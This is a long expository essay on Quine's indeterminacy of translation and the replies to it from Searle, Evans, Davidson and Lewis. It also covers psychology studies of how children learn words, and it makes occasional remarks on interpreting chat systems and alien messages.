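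Quine's comparison with physics doesn't show that, as Robert Kirk's dilemma made clear. Quine sets other physical facts aside because of his premise about behaviour, and the comparison gives readers who doubt that premise no new reason to do the same. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995) separates the claim that Quine has described all the relevant evidence from the claim that conflicting manuals fit it. Bostrom complains that Quine never specifies exactly what counts as evidence, which leaves the thesis vague. He thought nobody had yet given a good argument for or against it.

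Quine's two translators are supposed to agree in everything they are disposed to say, except when they translate. Kirk also noticed that they will disagree about an ordinary English sentence such as "He said that the solar system is at rest", which makes Quine's assumption easier to see. In his reply to Gilbert Harman, Quine conceded that they would disagree here and widened the exception to cover "said that", "believes that" and similar phrases. He argued that people can apply these phrases to a foreign speaker only after choosing a translation manual.

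Yet "He believes that the solar system is at rest" seems to be a sentence that could state a truth about the world. If the truths about nature include sentences like that, they settle the translation. Quine leaves such sentences out, and he and Chomsky disagree about whether he may.

Quine could still reasonably ask his critics what sort of fact they have in mind. He is fairly open-minded about the candidates. In *Replies* he describes accepting a sentence as a disposition, and a disposition as a hypothetical state of a person's internal mechanism. He also welcomes any inborn language mechanism, "however elaborate", that Chomsky can make intelligible and plausible. But he does not accept that such mechanisms single out one manual, because he insists that language learning depends on what people can observe of each other.

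Chomsky thought no science could meet this standard. *Inference, Explanation, and Other Frustrations* (Earman 1992) summarises a later paper in which he argues that the restrictions on the radical translator would undermine inquiry in the natural sciences. Chemists, for example, relied on valence for decades before physicists could explain it. Quine can't defend his restrictions with a general rule that a claim is neither true nor false unless observation could decide it. Then there would be no fact about whether A or B is true of the world either, so translation would have no additional indeterminacy. Chomsky's objection leaves the extra step unproved, but it doesn't identify the fact that would make one manual correct.

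If Chomsky is right, someone who receives an interstellar message may adopt the simplest translation that fits and treat it as probably true, but she has no more evidence for it than before. Unlike a physicist, who can run another experiment, she may have only the one message. Her sense of which theories of a language are plausible also comes entirely from human languages. A researcher studying an AI system is better placed, because she can keep experimenting and can include claims about the system's internal states in her theory from the start.

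### Knowing what one means

One's own mind is the obvious place to look for a fact that fixes meaning. In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (Searle, 2010; first published in 1987), John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind, agreed that Quine's behaviourist assumptions lead to indeterminacy. If only behaviour counts, nothing distinguishes a person who means "rabbit" from a person who means "undetached rabbit part" and gives all the same answers. But an English speaker knows that she means rabbits when she says "rabbit", so there is a fact about what she means, and one of the assumptions must be false.

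Quine can't avoid the objection by limiting his thesis to foreign languages, because he said it also applies to our own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock object on similar grounds. They argue that people have a special authority about what they mean, and know it differently from anyone who has to work it out by watching them.

Quine had rejected this kind of appeal in his 1968 reply to Chomsky, where he called it a "stubborn notion" that we can tell intuitively which idea a sentence expresses. Calling the notion stubborn doesn't refute it, but his defenders can offer an argument. If the speaker says, "By 'rabbit' I mean whole rabbits, and I don't mean their parts," an interpreter has to interpret that sentence too.

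In the small world of two dogs and a cat, "Rex" originally stood for dog *a*, and after the swap it stood for dog *b*. If we add the phrase "refers to" to the language and let each word be its own proxy, "refers to" holds between the name "Rex" and *a* on the original interpretation, and between the name "Rex" and *b* after the swap. The sentence "'Rex' refers to Rex" is therefore true on both interpretations, and "'Rex' refers to something other than Rex" is false on both. However emphatically the speaker says what her words refer to, an interpreter who has swapped everything will agree with her.

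This shows that she can't put the difference into words that exclude every rival interpretation, but not that she fails to know it. Searle's claim is about what she knows before she reports anything, and a defender of Quine has to ask what that knowledge consists of. If she pictures a rabbit, she has also pictured some rabbit parts and a brief stage of a rabbit. If she thinks the words "the whole animal", an interpreter can reinterpret those too. Searle can reply that she doesn't need to consult a picture or a phrase to know what she means, and the argument more or less stops there.

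Quine can grant part of her claim. She accepts "An ear is a rabbit part" and rejects "An ear is a rabbit", so her behaviour shows that she uses "rabbit" and "rabbit part" differently. He can also let her say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, since in "Ontological Relativity" he held that questions about reference end when people take the words of their own language at face value. But he denies that she is reporting a fact when she says this, if that means a fact that could make one interpretation of her words correct and the others wrong.

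Quine's claim that nothing determines whether a reader is thinking about rabbits or rabbit stages is hard to believe, because she has to grasp the difference between them to see that his readings are rivals at all. If she is more confident that she knows what she means than she is of Quine's premise about behaviour, she has good reason to side with Searle. But she still has to explain what fact determines her meaning, and Searle's appeal to her own case doesn't explain it.

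She also can't hand her evidence to a translator. If an extraterrestrial sender knows what it means in the way that she does, its message has a correct translation, but its knowledge doesn't help anyone find that translation. Translators can't simply assume that the sender has such knowledge either, because people credit one another with it on the basis of being so alike. A chat system asked whether it means rabbits or rabbit parts will probably say rabbits, but it has learned from human writing how people answer, and could say this whether or not it knew what it meant in anything like the way a person does. Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding, so he would not have accepted the answer as evidence.

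### White gavagai

Gareth Evans's objection relies only on public evidence. In "Identity and Predication" (1975), he asked what happens when speakers combine "gavagai" with other words. Williams's *Gavagai again* (2007) sets out the problem Evans raised about "white".

Suppose the villagers have a word that seems to mean "white" and use it with many nouns. A brown rabbit with one white foot hops past, and the linguist asks, "White gavagai?" The villagers say no. If "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts, they should have said yes, because the foot is a rabbit part and it is white. The linguist could try to save the rabbit-part reading by changing her translation of "white", but the obvious changes go wrong:

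| "White" applies to | Brown rabbit with a white foot: "White gavagai?" | White house: "White house?" |
|---|---|---|
| White things | Yes, wrongly: the foot is a white rabbit part | Yes |
| Parts of white rabbits | No | No, wrongly: nothing about the house is part of a rabbit |
| Parts of white things | Yes, wrongly: a toe is part of the white foot | Yes |

Negation makes the difficulty worse. Shown the same brown rabbit, the villagers will accept "Gavagai, not white" and reject "Gavagai, white". Shown a white rabbit next to a brown one, they will accept both sentences. If they were talking about parts, and "white" applied to white things, they should also accept both for the brown rabbit alone, because some of its parts are white and some aren't. Their answers make sense if they judge the colour of each rabbit as a whole.

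Evans used tense to argue against the rabbit-stage reading. Suppose a rabbit was running this morning and has since been eaten. He argued that the stage reading would either make "A rabbit was running" true of an animal that no longer exists, or let anything true of one stage be true of all the others at every time. Williams accepts an answer he finds in Crispin Wright and Mark Richard. "Earlier, a rabbit was running" is true in this case, while "Some rabbit here now was running earlier" is false. The linguist can translate the second sentence as "Some present stage belongs to the same rabbit as an earlier stage that was running". The eaten rabbit has no present stage, so the translation is also false, as it should be.

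### Translations that compensate

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard thought Evans's strategy was bound to fail, because the linguist can always adjust another part of her translation. For example, she might translate "white" as "part of a white rabbit" when it accompanies "gavagai" and normally when it accompanies "house". Every row of the table depends on her giving the word the same translation everywhere.

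Williams offers a general rule, so the manual doesn't need a separate entry for every noun. "White" applies to a part if the whole it belongs to has a white outer surface, and the accompanying noun indicates which whole is relevant. With "gavagai", the relevant whole is the rabbit. The white foot belongs to a brown rabbit, so "White gavagai" is false. With "foot", the relevant whole is the foot, so "White foot" is true. The rule also handles negation, because "white", when used with "gavagai", now applies either to every part of a given rabbit or to none.

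Jerry Fodor found a harder case. People deny that anything is both a rabbit and an ear. But if we translate "rabbit" as "rabbit part" and, by the same method, "ear" as "ear part", then the tip of a rabbit's ear is both, so "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" should be true. Williams tries making "rabbit" depend on the relevant whole too, so that the sentence is true only if the relevant whole changes halfway through. But a word like "ear" seems to cause just such a change, and he leaves this problem unsolved.

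The rabbit-stage reading does better, because the corresponding sentence would be something like "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which is unobjectionable. But it needs other adjustments. "John read *War and Peace* yesterday" can't mean that he read it at some instant yesterday, so Williams has to let some words apply to a stage relative to a longer stretch of time. He concludes that the stage reading fits ordinary speech, at least for the large fragment of English he considers, and that the rabbit-part reading fits most of it.

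Evans also complained that Quine had overlooked simplicity. According to Williams, Evans held that a word should be true of the things whose boundaries its speakers are sensitive to. The compensating translation of "white" rather supports Evans. To use the word as Williams describes, a villager has to notice where the whole rabbit begins and ends and judge its overall colour. If she is keeping track of whole rabbits anyway, it is hard to see what we would explain by saying that "gavagai" is true of their parts.

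Quine would have agreed that "rabbit" is the better translation to use, but he would have denied that its simplicity makes it true. The dispute therefore returns to Chomsky's question of whether linguists, like physicists, may treat simplicity as a reason for belief. Evans conceded that he couldn't guarantee that every rival would fail.

Evans's tests can't rule out proxy functions, because a translator who uses one changes "white" and "gavagai" together. Many philosophers would exclude the more extreme proxies by requiring a word to have some causal connection with the thing it stands for, so that "London" couldn't refer to a distant star. Williams points out that this requirement doesn't exclude rabbit parts and stages, which are present wherever rabbits are. A translator who accepts the requirement can use it to eliminate the distant candidates and Evans's tests to eliminate some of the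 nearby ones, but by accepting it she has abandoned Quine's view of which facts matter.

A sender could make such tests possible by including many combinations of words in a message and marking which are true. The receiver would still need to know what the combinations were about, and the language would need something like nouns, adjectives and "not". If its sentences only reported conditions, as "It's raining" does, there would be no predicates to combine. A chat system answers in a language that has predicates, and a researcher can ask it about as many oddly coloured rabbits as she needs. Its answers can support translating a word as "rabbit" rather than "rabbit part", much as a villager's would. The numbers inside the system aren't already divided into nouns and adjectives, so before applying Evans's tests to them, the researcher would have to find out whether anything in them combines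 in the same way.

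## The reply that speakers must be read as mostly right and rational

Gareth Evans's tests work only if the villagers are usually right about rabbits. When a villager looks at a brown rabbit with one white foot and says no to "White gavagai?", the linguist takes his answer as evidence that "gavagai" doesn't mean "rabbit part". But if he had mistaken the white foot for a brown one, he would have said no whether the word meant "rabbit" or "rabbit part". The linguist can learn what his words mean only by assuming that he saw what she saw and judged it much as she would.

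Donald Davidson built his account of interpretation on the assumption that speakers are mostly right and rational, which philosophers call the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the name to Neil Wilson, who gave it to a similar rule in 1959. Quine's advice to distrust translations that attribute strange beliefs to people was a modest version of the principle. Davidson relied on it much more heavily, arguing that an interpreter who did not take speakers to be right about most things could not interpret them at all.

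### Belief and meaning together

People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means in their language and partly because of what they believe. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, illustrates this with two friends watching a ketch sail by. One says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands, so she may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl. But if she has good eyes and a clear view, she more likely uses "yawl" for the boats that her friend calls ketches. He can't decide what she means without also deciding what she believes.

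The two friends share a language, so one odd word stands out against everything they agree on. Davidson asked how an interpreter could begin without that background, a task he called "radical interpretation" in a 1973 paper. The interpreter's evidence is a record of which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. She can tell that someone holds a sentence true before she knows what it means or which belief it expresses.

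The interpreter must therefore work out both what the speaker believes and what his sentences mean from one set of observations. Charity lets her fix the beliefs by assuming, as far as she can, that the speaker believes what she does about their surroundings. If a speaker regularly holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, she takes him to believe that it is raining, and infers that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining.

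Quine's translator produces a manual that pairs sentences with sentences, whereas Davidson's interpreter produces a theory from which she can derive the condition under which each of the speaker's sentences is true. Davidson borrowed the form of the theory from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had shown how to define truth for a formal language with a finite list of rules. Tarski relied on correct translations to check his results. Davidson wanted to explain translation, so he couldn't rely on it and asked only that the results be true. But a result can be true and still be useless to an interpreter. "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green, but nobody could learn from it what "Snow is white" means. Davidson expected the interpreter to rule out such results by checking how the speaker uses the same words in other sentences and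 on other occasions.

### Two animals and four words

Suppose that a speaker keeps a dog and a goat, and that the interpreter has picked out four of his words. "Kip" and "Tolo" seem to be names, and "muna" and "resh" seem to be predicates. On three occasions she notes what the animals are doing and which sentences he holds true:

| | The dog is | The goat is | Sentences he holds true |
|---|---|---|---|
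| Morning | asleep | eating | "Kip muna", "Tolo resh" |
| Noon | eating | eating | "Kip resh", "Tolo resh" |
| Evening | asleep | asleep | "Kip muna", "Tolo muna" |

She might try a theory with four entries. "Kip" refers to the dog, "Tolo" refers to the goat, "muna" is true of whatever is asleep, and "resh" is true of whatever is eating. She also needs a rule that a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to. It follows that "Kip muna" is true if and only if the dog is asleep, and she can derive the conditions for the other three sentences in the same way. With further rules for words such as "not" and "and", the theory would cover infinitely many sentences.

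Here is how this theory, reading A, compares with three others:

| Reading | "Kip" | "Tolo" | "muna" is true of | "resh" is true of | Held-true sentences that come out true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the dog | the goat | things asleep | things eating | 6 of 6 |
| B | the goat | the dog | things eating | things asleep | 2 of 6 |
| C | the goat | the dog | things asleep | things eating | 4 of 6 |
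| D | the goat | the dog | things whose companion is asleep | things whose companion is eating | 6 of 6 |

In the morning, reading B fits as well as reading A. By noon, B is right only if the speaker believes that both animals are asleep while they eat in front of him. His answers don't contradict B, because people can be wrong, and an interpreter willing to attribute enough strange mistakes to him could keep B forever. The interpreter rejects B only because she assumes that he can see what his animals are doing, and this assumption also counts against C.

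Charity can't exclude D, which uses a proxy function that maps each animal to the other. D gives every sentence the same truth condition as A does, so the speaker is right equally often on both readings.

Some of the remaining freedom doesn't depend on proxies, because the interpreter can also choose between attributing a mistake to the speaker and giving his word a different meaning. Suppose that the goat lies down with its eyes shut, still chewing, and the speaker says "Tolo muna". The interpreter thinks the goat is eating. "Muna" might mean "asleep", in which case he is mistaken, or "lying with its eyes shut", in which case he is right. Hearing the word on more occasions might help her choose. But Davidson thought that when people differ from us, neither a general principle nor an appeal to evidence can force us to locate the difference in their beliefs rather than in their concepts.

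The scores in the table are only a crude measure of charity. Nobody can count a person's beliefs, and Davidson wanted an interpreter to allow for mistakes that she can explain. If the speaker saw the goat from across a field at dusk, the interpreter would do better to suppose that he misidentified it than to invent a new meaning for "muna".

### Why Davidson thought charity was compulsory

Davidson wrote that charity "is not an option" but a condition of having a workable theory. He reasoned that an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true cannot begin without assuming a great deal about the speaker's beliefs. She can't discover those beliefs first, because she would need to understand the speaker's words to do so. She must therefore start by assuming that she and the speaker generally agree, and then use that assumption to identify particular disagreements.

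This is a convincing account of how an interpreter has to begin, but a less convincing reason to think that speakers really are mostly right, because an interpreter may need to make an assumption that is false. Davidson therefore also needs the claim that a speaker's beliefs and meanings are nothing beyond what an ideally placed interpreter would attribute to him. Quine's premise about behaviour had a similar role, and a reader who agreed with John Searle about "rabbit" is likely to resist Davidson's claim for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports that Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who have written several critical works on this part of his philosophy, are largely negative about the strength of his arguments.

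### Fahrenheit and Celsius

Davidson accepted that several theories would remain. One of his examples takes "Rome" to refer to an area a hundred miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas a hundred miles south of Italian cities. He thought this was harmless and compared it to measuring temperature. A Celsius thermometer reads 20 when a Fahrenheit one reads 68, but nobody concludes that temperature is unreal or that either thermometer is wrong. An interpreter can choose A or D as long as she does not mix them, just as we choose a temperature scale and keep to it. Davidson therefore concluded that the facts about meaning can be stated in more than one way, whereas Quine had concluded that there was no fact about which translation is correct.

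The comparison works well for readings A and D. We convert Celsius into Fahrenheit by multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, and we convert A into D by swapping the animals and adjusting the predicates. The first conversion preserves the temperature described, and the second preserves the truth condition of every whole sentence.

Davidson also applied the thermometer comparison to cases like that of the chewing goat, where it is harder to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view of someone who calls emeralds "blue". One interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, while another takes her to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. But the two interpreters disagree about whether she has made a mistake, and people with different thermometers don't disagree in that way.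 The emerald case looks closer to what Quine had in mind when he said that one translation manual might give a true English sentence where another gave a false one.

### Everything physical about Karl

The critics in the previous section did not explain what kind of fact could make one of two rival translations right. Lewis (1974) proposes an answer in *Radical Interpretation*. He imagines a man, Karl, and supposes that we know everything about him as a physical system, including the state and history of every particle in his body and what he would do in circumstances that never arise. Lewis then asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means.

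He was explicitly asking what makes one interpretation of Karl correct, not how anyone could find this out. He agreed with Quine that a question about meaning has no answer if the physical facts leave it open, but he didn't restrict those facts to behaviour. This difference matters in Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies radical interpretation to AI systems.

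Lewis's answer is that the correct interpretation is the one that best satisfies the principles by which people ordinarily understand one another. He thought these principles implicitly define words such as "belief" and "desire", so that a state which violated them too badly would not be a belief at all. He listed six:

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires roughly what we would have believed and desired in his place |
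| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he behaves |
| Truthfulness | He tries to utter sentences only when they are true, and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | Unless he has a reason to deceive, the sentences he is disposed to utter express what he believes |
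| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

Charity here allows for more error than a rule of simple agreement would. Someone whose teachers all told him that bad air causes fever has good reason to believe it, and an interpreter should not credit him with the germ theory of disease. Lewis suggested looking for a single method of learning from evidence that would lead from our experience to our beliefs, and from the experience of Karl, the speaker being interpreted, to something close to his. He made a similar suggestion about basic values. The fit need only be approximate, since upbringing might teach Karl to like raw eel or to generalise too hastily.

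Rationalization cannot settle what someone believes and wants without charity. Suppose that Karl raises his arm at a bus stop. One interpreter might say that he wants the bus to stop, which is worth 10 units to him, and that he thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping if he raises his arm and a 10 per cent chance otherwise. If the effort subtracts 1 unit, the expected value of raising his arm is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, against 0.1 × 10 = 1 for keeping it down, so raising it is rational. Another interpreter might say that he wants the bus to drive past and thinks that raising his arm will probably make it do so. With the same numbers, raising it is equally rational. Charity excludes the second reading if Karl has watched buses stop for raised arms all his life, because he would then have no reason to expect the opposite.

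Truthfulness connects these attitudes with words. If "Ionlay!" is true when a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, should believe there is one when he hears it, and should expect his neighbours to want and believe the same. Lewis complained that Davidson's method made little use of such facts, treating language mainly as a record of people's beliefs and giving too little attention to language as a social practice, or to how people show their beliefs when they aren't speaking. Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, and then the meanings of his words.

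He still expected some indeterminacy. He thought it hopeless to deny that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what individual words refer to. He also allowed for cases in which no interpretation satisfies all the principles and several compromises do equally well, as might happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still attribute different beliefs, desires or truth conditions to Karl. He wrote that anyone who proved that the known principles allowed this would have proved only that some principle was still missing.

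Lewis called this a "credo", which is fair, because it is hard to see what could refute it. It does have some content, since he required the principles to be common-sense platitudes about people and so couldn't add just any rule that broke a tie. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) defends the theory and argues that several common objections come from misunderstandings of it. But a credo is not an argument that the missing principle exists. Quine had promised that there would be such ties, but neither he nor Lewis had an example.

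### Better candidates for meaning

In 1975 Lewis still left the reference of "gavagai" open. He wrote that a linguist could produce one good grammar in which the word was true of rabbits and another in which it was true of their time-slices, "and that's that". He changed his mind in response to an argument by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam.

Suppose that our words refer to whatever would make our theory of the world true. Putnam pointed out that if a theory is consistent and the world contains enough things, someone can always assign references to its words that make it true, whatever else the world is like. This applies even to the ideal theory that scientists would reach at the end of inquiry. Adding a requirement on reference does not seem to rule out such assignments. If we say that a word must refer to something that causes us to use it, we have only added a sentence containing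 the word "causes" to our theory, and someone can assign that word a strange reference too.

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, agrees that we can't fix the reference of our words by saying what we want them to refer to. But he took it as obvious that they have fairly definite meanings, so he inferred that something else must help to fix them. He proposed that it lies in the things referred to. Some properties are natural, meaning that the things which have them really are alike, and natural properties are better candidates for being what a word means. He developed the idea in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), where he wrote that bits of gold are all of a kind in a way that grue things are not. ("Grue" is Nelson Goodman's invented word for things that are green until a certain time and blue afterwards. Before that time, every use of "green" fits "grue" just as well.)

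Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, explains that for Lewis the perfectly natural properties are probably those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that any other property is more natural the more briefly it can be defined in terms of them. An interpretation has to fit how people use their sentences, and it is better the more natural the properties it assigns to their words.

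For example, readings A and D of the dog and goat sentences fit the speaker's use equally well. A definition of "asleep" in physical terms would be enormously long, but a definition of "has a companion that is asleep" would be even longer, because it would include all of that and also define "companion". The same is true of "eating". The names make no difference, since both readings use the same two animals. D therefore has longer definitions overall, so A is the better reading by this standard.

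The ranking is useful here only if it is independent of language. Some people might have as their basic word "slompanion", which is true of anything whose companion is asleep. In a yard with two animals, they could define "asleep" as "has a companion that is a slompanion", and by their standards reading D would be the simple one. So Lewis needs there to be a fact about whose basic vocabulary is closer to the structure of the world, and neither we nor they can be the ones who decide it.

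Many philosophers find that fact suspicious. Williams describes the distinction between natural and unnatural properties as "more-or-less primitive", so Lewis doesn't explain it in terms of anything else. He seems to have found several interpretations that fit equally well and declared that the world makes the one we wanted correct. Quine might say that Lewis has treated the linguist's sensible habit of translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" as a fact about nature. Lewis could reply that he had other reasons to believe in natural properties, since he also used them to explain scientific laws and causation. Williams adds that they help to explain why simplicity matters. A theory can look simple merely because someone has chosen convenient words for it, so scientists can compare the simplicity of theories objectively only if some vocabulary is privileged. On this view, Lewis's rule for meaning is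 the rule that the simplest adequate theory of a language is correct, which Chomsky would have welcomed. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* (2015) instead looks for versions of Lewis's accounts, including his account of reference, that don't need perfectly natural properties.

Another worry is that naturalness will pick out the wrong meaning. Jade consists of two different minerals, and each is surely more natural than the category that contains both. Yet people called both minerals jade for centuries, and it would be odd to say they were wrong half the time. Lewis can answer that fit with people's use of the word also matters, and outweighs naturalness in this case. But he gives no exact rule for weighing the two. Williams discusses a harder case, from Hartry Field. When physicists before Einstein talked about "mass", their usage fitted two quantities that later physics distinguishes,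 only one of which is the same for every observer. Field concluded that their word did not refer definitely to either. Someone who believes in natural properties could say that it referred all along to the one physicists now find more interesting, but this may be a generous interpretation of Newton rather than a discovery about what he meant.

Naturalness is also a weak guide to the difference between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts. Nobody can define either in terms of particles, so nobody knows how much shorter the definition of rabbits is, or whether it is shorter at all. Naturalness also excludes D by only a small margin.

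### A language that nobody could translate

Davidson concluded from his account of interpretation that we can make no sense of a language wholly untranslatable into our own. A quick argument for this is that any evidence that we could never interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech, so we could never have evidence of an untranslatable language. Davidson believed the conclusion, but admitted that this argument does little more than make translatability part of the definition of a language.

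Davidson therefore asked what else could make something a language. One suggestion is that a language organises the world. He replied that people organise a closet by arranging the things in it, so a language that organised the world would have to distinguish many of the same things as ours, and we could translate a good deal of it. Another suggestion is that a language, or the theory its speakers express in it, fits experience. Davidson held that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true. An untranslatable language would then be one in which speakers say largely true things that we can't translate. He doubted that we understand this description, because Tarski's test for a theory of truth requires us to match each sentence with a translation of it, and he thought we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation.

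The last step is questionable. Tarski's test requires a translation into the language of whoever states the theory, who need not be one of us. Speakers of a very remote language could state the truth conditions of their sentences in their own language, just as we can say that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. If we couldn't translate their language, we couldn't state a theory of truth for it, but it wouldn't follow that they had no language.

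Davidson discussed an objection that makes the remote language easier to imagine. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but the differences would add up so that we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He answered that we would first have to know that the Saturnian was translating. If a Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated *him* correctly. This is a good reason to doubt the evidence in that case, but it does not show that Plutonian is impossible. Thomas Nagel made a related point in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. If one of them argued that there could be no thoughts that people like him were unable to understand, he would be wrong, and we would be the proof. (Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have objected to Davidson with AI systems in mind.)

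Davidson's better argument is that speech requires detailed beliefs, and that we can't attribute detailed beliefs to speakers without translating what they say. To assert that perseverance keeps honour bright, someone must at least present himself as believing it. It is hard to see how an observer could attribute that belief to a creature whose sentences she couldn't translate. But she might have evidence that the creature had complicated beliefs without knowing what they were. If two creatures exchanged long signals and then built a machine together, each making parts that fitted the other's, she would have good reason to think that the signals carried instructions. Davidson would say, correctly, that she has already begun to interpret the signals, but she may never get any further.

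Davidson was more willing to accept partial failures of translation. One language may have a simple word with no equivalent in another, and we can explain the difference as long as we can translate most of what surrounds it. How much of a difference this allows depends on what counts as our language. Nobody in 1600 could have translated "Neutrinos lack mass" into the English of the time, but English speakers later acquired the words. If Davidson means that we could translate any language after extending our own far enough, his claim is much easier to believe, and it no longer rules out speakers whose concepts we have yet to acquire.

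Even if he is right, the receiver of an interstellar signal can't conclude that the signal isn't language just because she fails to translate it. His claim is about what someone could translate with enough evidence, and she may have very little.

### Reading ourselves into the speaker

Lewis saw that charity makes the interpreter's own opinions the standard. He imagined someone objecting that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, and replied, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a fair answer if Karl is human, because the interpreter then has independent reasons to expect him to notice the same things, learn from them in a similar way, and care about food and pain.

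These reasons weaken as the speaker becomes less like the interpreter. Suppose the owner of the dog and the goat is a creature that sees badly but senses body heat. Mammals cool a little when they sleep, so it might say "muna" of an animal that has cooled and "resh" of one that has not. Reading A would still score six out of six. The interpreter could discover her mistake by noting what the creature says about a sleeping goat with a fever, but she would have to think of the test, and if she follows the principle of charity, she will tend to assume that the creature notices what she notices. If she couldn't guess what senses a speaker had, she wouldn't know which tests to try. Desires might be even harder to interpret, since a creature with a different evolutionary history may share none of our basic values.

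Lewis later made the interpretation of an individual depend on others of its kind. *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983) compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. A physical state of the calculator means that a particular number is in its memory because of what that state does in properly working calculators of the same model, even if it does something else in the faulty one. Likewise, a strange person can have ordinary beliefs because of how the same states work in other people. But this requires us to know what kind of thing we are interpreting. Lewis admitted that when it is unclear which kind is relevant, and different choices lead to different interpretations, the individual's beliefs and meanings are to that extent indeterminate. The receiver of a single message doesn't know what the sender's kind is like. A researcher can examine many copies of an AI system, but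 she would still have to decide whether its kind is that one model or every system trained in a similar way.

Charity can also succeed too easily with a chat system. Because the system learned from human writing, it will produce many sentences that the researcher holds true. Reading it as mostly right therefore works very well, but the agreement may come from copying rather than from beliefs of its own. Lewis would require more, including a desire to avoid saying what is false, and would look for evidence of that desire in everything else the speaker does. Many chat systems do little besides produce text, so the researcher has much less of this evidence than she would have for a villager, whom she can watch feeding his goat.

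## The reply that shared human biases narrow the choice

An interpreter who relies on charity expects the speaker to notice much the same things as she does. Developmental psychologists have tested a version of this expectation on young children, who face Quine's problem with fewer resources than his linguist has. A two-year-old, for example, can't ask which expression means "is the same as". Yet young children learn eight to ten new words a day, according to an estimate in *Ontological categories guide young children's inductions of word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1991).

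A common explanation is that most rival hypotheses never occur to the child. Suppose people are inclined from an early age to take a new word for an animal as the name of the whole animal and others like it. A child with this inclination learns "rabbit" without considering rabbit stages, from parents who learned it the same way. The linguist who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" has the same inclination. If the villagers share it, her first guess will usually match the one they made as children.

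### Whole objects and shapes

In 1988 Ellen Markman and Gwyn Wachtel showed three-year-olds two objects, only one of which the children could name, and asked for one of them, using a nonsense syllable as its name. The children tended to choose the object they couldn't name. Banerjee and Gangopadhyay (2026) explain in *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* that children readily took a new word as the name of an unfamiliar object. If the only object present was familiar, children resisted giving it a second name and took the word to stand for one of its parts or attributes. In Banerjee and Gangopadhyay's own experiment, 24 children aged four to seven remembered new names for unfamiliar objects but did poorly when a speaker gave a new name to a familiar one.

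A child first guesses that a new word names a whole object, but she must be able to give up that guess because languages also have words for parts. Once she knows "rabbit", she can take "ear" to mean something other than the whole animal.

Psychologists call the tendency to give each object only one name "mutual exclusivity". Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues, in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, combined 146 results from 48 papers and found that when children heard a new word, they chose the unfamiliar object more often than chance by an average of 1.27 standard deviations, which is a large effect. The effect depended heavily on age. In one study they discuss, 14-month-olds preferred the familiar object, 16-month-olds had no preference, and 17-month-olds preferred the unfamiliar one. Children who knew more words showed the tendency more strongly, and other studies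 have found it weaker in children learning several languages. Children therefore seem to acquire at least some of it from the language they hear.

A child also has to decide which other things share the name. Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones (1988) showed two- and three-year-olds a small U-shaped object, called it a "dax", and asked which of several other objects were daxes too. Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook illustration of the experiment, shows that the children most often chose objects of the same shape, even if the size or surface texture was different. The preference is tied to naming, since children who are asked to find a match without hearing a name don't show the same bias, according to *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees*. Children don't reliably extend names by shape until they know a good many nouns, so some psychologists think that learning their first nouns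 teaches them to attend to shape.

### Objects and stuff

Quine thought that a child's first words pick out recurring portions of experience, so that "mama" and "water" work in much the same way. The child learns to distinguish individual things from stuff like water only by mastering the English grammar that marks the difference, such as plurals, "a" and "another".

Soja and colleagues designed three experiments to test this view. In some trials of the second, an experimenter showed a child an object, such as a kidney-shaped lump of orange wax, and said, "This is my blicket." She then offered a purple plaster kidney and some pieces of orange wax, and asked the child to point to the blicket. In other trials, she named a substance, such as hair gel, arranged in an elaborate shape. The child could then choose a different substance in the same shape or the original substance in a different shape.

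The 24 two-year-olds chose the match in shape and number on 89 per cent of the trials with solid objects, but on 32 per cent of those with substances. For 24 children aged about two and a half, the figures were 91 and 16 per cent. The substances had more complex shapes, so if the children had been drawn to the most striking feature, they should have chosen by shape more often for the substances than for the solid objects.

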